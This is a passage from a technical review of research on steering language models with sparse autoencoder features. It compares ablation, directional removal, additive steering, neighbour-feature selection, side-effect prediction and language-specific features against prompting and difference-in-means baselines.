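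The cause of the answerability failures is harder to identify. The dictionary may contain only narrow features for particular kinds of unanswerable question, or it may contain a general one that the SQuAD search didn't select. Searching several datasets together for a feature that works on all of them would help distinguish these possibilities.

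## Which features can be used to change a model's behaviour

The case for general features as the best targets for changing a model's behaviour rests on three premises that the evidence only partly supports. A general feature should fire on every case of a concept, so that changing it affects all of them at once. The change should have the same effect in every context, because the feature represents one thing, and it should disturb little else. If all three held, a developer who wanted a model to stop giving medical advice could turn down one feature for medical advice instead of finding a separate one for every illness.

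### Coverage depends on the intervention

Ablating a general feature can miss some cases because of absorption. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a "starts with S" feature fires on seven of ten S words, while other features cover "short", "small" and "sound". Ablating the general feature doesn't affect those three words, because it is inactive on them and there is nothing to remove. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, points out that multiplying an inactive feature's activation by any number also has no effect, but adding the feature's direction does.

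Two other interventions work whether or not the feature fires. Directional ablation removes everything in the activation that lies along the feature's direction, whichever feature put it there. Additive steering adds the same multiple of the direction to every activation, or subtracts it to suppress the concept. The table applies all three to the earlier example, where the parent concept has direction $a$, the child has direction $c$, and the child's feature has absorbed the parent's:

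| Activation | Share of tokens | Ablate the parent feature | Remove direction $a$ | Subtract $a$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a + c$ | 1% | $a + c$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 | $-a$ |

Ablating the feature leaves the parent concept in place on 1% of tokens. Removing the direction $a$ eliminates the concept on every token, but in a real model it would also remove part of any unrelated concept whose direction overlaps with $a$. Subtracting $a$ at every token changes the 90% of tokens where the concept was absent.

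*Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses SAEs to study the personas of AI assistants, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behavior the researchers knew it was tied to. Split or redundant features can still produce that behavior, so the study tests features by adding and subtracting their directions instead. However, *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) points out that successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses it, especially if steering pushes the activation outside its natural range.

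### Adding a feature's neighbors

If several features carry a concept, one can intervene on all of them together. Methods for doing this usually rank features by how much their activations differ between examples with and without the desired behaviour, then add up the directions of the top-ranked ones, often a hundred or more. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, suspected that such rankings overlook some of the narrow features that splitting produces. In one test, they kept the 50 top-ranked features and added 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of the 32 sets they made this way steered better than the top 100.

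Their own method keeps the number of features the same, but fills part of the set with features whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, weighting each in proportion to its similarity. They tested it on two models, with four ranking methods and three tasks: handling conflicts between sources of knowledge, changing sentiment and making text less toxic. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was in reducing toxicity with Llama 2 7B. In a separate test on the larger Gemma 3 12B, the success rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons.

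The choice of neighbors seems to matter. With one ranking method on Gemma 2 2B, the top-ranked features alone reduced toxicity in 68.6% of cases. Adding similar neighbors raised this to 70.2%, while adding random features instead lowered it to 67.0%. Using ten times as many top-ranked features gave 66.2%.

It's less clear that the neighbors are pieces of a split feature. In the examples Liu and colleagues list, the similarities range from 0.18 to 0.54, well below the usual cut-off of 0.7 for a match. A feature for strong anger has a plausible neighbor for profanity, but their similarity is only 0.20. A feature for medical test results has a higher similarity, 0.44, to a neighbor that fires on punctuation marks.

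### Predicting consistency and side effects

A feature has the same effect in every context only if the model's later layers respond to its direction in the same way each time. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured this for 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of Wikipedia passages, including some where the feature didn't fire, and recorded the change in the logits, the model's scores for every possible next token. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in passage $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over $n$ passages, the feature's stability is

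$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(\Delta_i,\bar\Delta)\big|.$$

This measure is 1 if steering changes the scores in the same proportions everywhere. It is unrelated to seed stability. Because the measure takes an absolute value, a feature that raises the scores of certain words in one passage and lowers them in another still counts as stable, so Duan also reports a version that keeps the sign.

To measure collateral change, Duan took a set of commonly active features from an SAE on a later layer and counted how many changed by more than 0.05. Duan then divided this count by the average size of the change in the logits, because otherwise a feature that did almost nothing would score well.

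Duan tried to predict both measures from properties that can be computed without steering, including how similar a feature's direction is to the nearest other directions, which features fire alongside it, and how strongly its direction directly affects the output scores. In all four models, such properties predicted the results better than firing frequency alone, raising the correlation between predicted and measured ranks by 0.19 for Gemma 2 2B and by 0.39 to 0.45 for the others. Firing frequency is the study's closest measure of breadth, so knowing that a feature is general is probably little help in predicting how cleanly it will steer.

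Crowding could increase side effects because adding a small amount $\alpha$ of direction $d$ changes a later feature by about $\alpha\, g \cdot d$, where the vector $g$ describes what that feature is sensitive to. If $g$ has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $d$, adding one unit of $d$ changes the later feature by about 0.3, six times the threshold. In GPT-2 small, crowding was the best single predictor of collateral change, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the direct effect on the output scores was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46.

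Duan also used the predictions to choose features that hadn't been part of the fitting, and steered with them on new passages:

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral change, predicted clean | Collateral change, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
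| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 small improved significantly on both stability and collateral change. Pythia improved on stability, and Gemma and Llama improved on collateral change. The stability scores for Gemma and Llama are low even for features that should be clean, but they can't be compared directly with the smaller models' scores, because the same coefficient may be a much weaker intervention in a larger model.

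Duan repeated the Llama analysis with a dictionary of about 128,000 features instead of 32,000. The advantage over firing frequency fell only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.42, but choosing features by their predictions became less reliable. This comparison measures how predictable side effects are, so it doesn't show whether features from the wider dictionary have more of them.

The steering strength also matters. Ronge and colleagues steered Llama with a feature for the effects of coffee on health. Steering worked well at a factor of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8. A feature for tennis made the model write about other sports.

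### Crowded features need a smaller push

Side effects usually grow with the strength of the intervention, so it helps to know how strong an intervention each feature needs. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied features related to refusing harmful requests. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points.

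Features in crowded parts of the dictionary tended to need smaller coefficients to reach the target. The correlation between a feature's coefficient and its average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbors was −0.55 in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, between −0.29 and −0.51 in two layers of Gemma 2 2B, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. There was no such correlation in the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B, or among the Qwen3 8B features that could reach the target.

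Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with a crowded feature also activates its neighbors, which push towards refusal too. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of other features. But the neighbors can't literally be the cause, because the model receives only the added vector and would respond the same way if someone deleted every other feature from the dictionary. More likely, crowded features lie in a region of activation space where changes affect whether the model refuses.

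A narrow feature that results from splitting often has close neighbours, so a small intervention on it may be enough to change the model's behaviour. This would favour narrow features, but Duan found that in GPT-2 small, features with close neighbours also cause more side effects. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, so nobody has yet shown, for the same features, whether the smaller intervention outweighs the additional side effects.

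### Detecting a concept and producing it

People usually choose a feature for steering by looking at the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that this is often misleading. They took 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction would promote most if it acted directly on the output.

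They then computed two scores. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens it fires on most strongly that are also in its list. For the output score, they turned the feature up strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the listed tokens became. If the highest-ranked of those tokens has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the output score is the increase in

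$$\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p.$$

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Weak steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

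Features with high input scores were mainly in the first half of each model, and those with high output scores were mainly in the last third. Features in the middle layers scored low on both. This makes sense because early layers process the input text and late layers prepare the next word.

When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some of this increase is expected, because the selection and the test use the same lists. The improvement also appeared when they considered only late layers, so the choice of layer does not fully explain it.

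These results help to explain why the breadth of a feature's firing is a poor guide to how well it can control the model. The encoder determines where a feature fires, but additive steering uses only the decoder direction. Two features with the same direction would therefore have the same effect when added in equal amounts, even if one fired ten times as often. A "starts with S" feature that never fires on "short" can still push the model towards S on that word. Breadth directly matters only for ablation, which has an effect only on inputs where the feature fires.

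Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards safer answers to prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Morise chose features by their estimated effect on the overall pattern of firing, and many of them fired about as often on harmful answers as on harmless ones. Of the ten most influential features, four fired on safety-related content or on phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six fired on general phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", and few people looking for a safety feature would choose them.

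A feature's description score is also a poor guide to whether steering with it will work. In the SAEs that Jedryszek and Crook trained, the correlation between description score and steering success was 0.06 without their penalty on weights and 0.14 with it. Steering succeeded about twice as often with the penalty. They attribute the improvement to the removal of redundant or rarely used features. If those features steered badly, removing them would raise the average success rate even without any improvement in the remaining features.

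### Specific features for specific languages

The best evidence for context-specific features comes from work on languages. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used translations of the same sentences to find features that fire much more strongly in one language than in nine others. Removing the directions of a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but had little effect on its predictions in the others. This directional ablation acts on every token, so the effect in other languages wasn't small simply because the features were off there.

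In some layers, removing both French features damaged the model's French more than the two separate removals combined, perhaps because each feature can partly make up for the loss of the other. The effect on Japanese was close to zero, but the model's Spanish got worse in several layers. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Subtracting a language's features mainly harmed predictions in that language, and did so more selectively than the same intervention on language-specific neurons. Adding them had little effect on predictions in that language but sometimes severely disrupted predictions in others. This pattern is desirable for making the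 model switch languages, and the model did switch more often as the researchers increased the strength of the intervention, but its text also became less coherent. English was an exception to the general pattern, possibly because it dominates the training data and the SAEs divide it into finer features.

A feature counted as language-specific if it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in its language, and was less than half as likely to fire in any other. Such a feature can be specific to French but general across all kinds of French text. It makes a good target because its scope matches that of the behaviour the researchers wanted to change, whereas a feature for French cooking terms would be too narrow and one for Romance languages too broad.

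The right boundary also depends on whether the aim is to suppress an answer or to replace it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes attempts to change a model's answer by suppressing features for the original answer and strengthening features for a new one. Random sets of features suppressed the original answer about as often as sets chosen by their labels, but they rarely produced the new one. In a group of prompts about products, random sets succeeded 7.6% of the time, even after a search for the best strength, while the chosen sets succeeded 41.7% of the time. The paper concludes that suppressing an answer requires coverage, while producing a particular new answer requires specific features. Successful suppression is therefore weak evidence that a feature's label is correct, unless random features fail at the same task.

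Specific features can also determine where to intervene. Deng and colleagues made a steering vector from the difference between average activations in two languages, and added it only on tokens where features for the original language were active. Across three models and nine languages, this changed the output language more often than adding a vector to every token in 21 of 27 cases, and did less damage to other languages in 25. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the selective version steered three layers and the other only one. But the selective version uses a feature's firing pattern to detect whether a concept is present, which the pattern does show.

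### Why a single local feature can miss its target

Specific features work less well for continuous concepts, because the right vector to add depends on the starting activation. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and each has its own feature (tiling). Adding one unit of the Thursday feature to Monday gives a vector that points halfway between the two days, between Tuesday and Wednesday, with a length of only 0.45. Adding three units instead brings the direction within 12 degrees of Thursday, but makes the vector more than twice the normal length.

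The missing step is to remove Monday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses a method that does this. It draws a smooth closed curve $\sigma$ through the average activations for the seven days and replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h + \sigma(u) - c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the average for the day in the prompt and $u$ is the target position on the curve. In the example, this lands exactly on Thursday. A general "weekday" feature wouldn't help, because adding it would push every day in the same direction.

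*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives evidence for steering along such curves, using questions like "What is four days after Monday?" The problem may extend beyond calendars. *Curveball Steering* (2026) examined eight concepts in Llama 3.2 1B, including power-seeking and humor, and found that the best steering direction varied between regions of activation space. Its curved steering method helped most where curvature was high.

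### Few studies isolate breadth

Testing whether general features steer better would require comparing a parent feature with its children, matching the size of their intended effects and measuring what else changes. Few studies vary only the breadth of the features. In the concept-removal test by Leask and colleagues, for example, narrow dictionaries tended to do better, but they also differed in which concepts they contained.

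Khan and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Features in the wider dictionary were more similar to their nearest neighbors (0.55 on average, compared with 0.39). Yet the average coefficient needed to reach the target was 3.39 for both dictionaries, and almost the same number of features never reached it (11 and 12 out of 100). The researchers had already selected features that were related to refusal and affected the model's output, so the result suggests that suitable features steer about equally well at both widths. It doesn't show whether the features in the wider dictionary were more specific.

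### Comparison with simpler methods

Anyone who wants to change a model's behavior can also do it without a dictionary. The simplest way is to ask for the behavior in the prompt. Another is to add the difference between average activations on examples with and without it, which is called difference in means. Arad and colleagues compared SAE features with results from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text for whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The scores for Gemma 2 9B were:

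| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, AxBench's result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting features by output score improves on AxBench's result two- to threefold. Compared with their own rerun, the improvement was 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The selection also drops concepts whose features have low output scores, while the average for prompting includes those concepts. Even with this advantage, SAE features scored about half as well as prompting.

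The ranking of methods depends on the task. Liu and colleagues found that on Llama 2 7B, all four SAE methods beat difference in means on all three tasks, even without the added neighbors. On Gemma 2 2B, difference in means was slightly better at handling knowledge conflicts. Morise steered Gemma 2 9B to ask particular types of question, such as those about causes or alternatives, and steering beat prompting on five of seven types. But Morise reported the best result over a range of steering strengths, which favors steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

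Reliability may be a bigger weakness of dictionary-based steering than average performance. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) review ways to adapt language models in *From Weights to Activations*. They rate steering with activation differences as reliable, but rate the evidence that dictionary-based steering is reliable as mixed. They also rate dictionary-based steering as generalizing to new settings, while the evidence that steering with activation differences does so is rated as mixed.

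Steering is unreliable partly because the result can depend on the random seed used to train the dictionary. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries for a model trained on astronomical data, using interventions of equal size. Every dictionary steered better than a random direction, but only two beat difference in means. Three dictionaries with the same width and sparsity, trained from different seeds, scored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. That spread is larger than the gap between the typical dictionary and difference in means, so testing a single dictionary could easily favor the wrong method.
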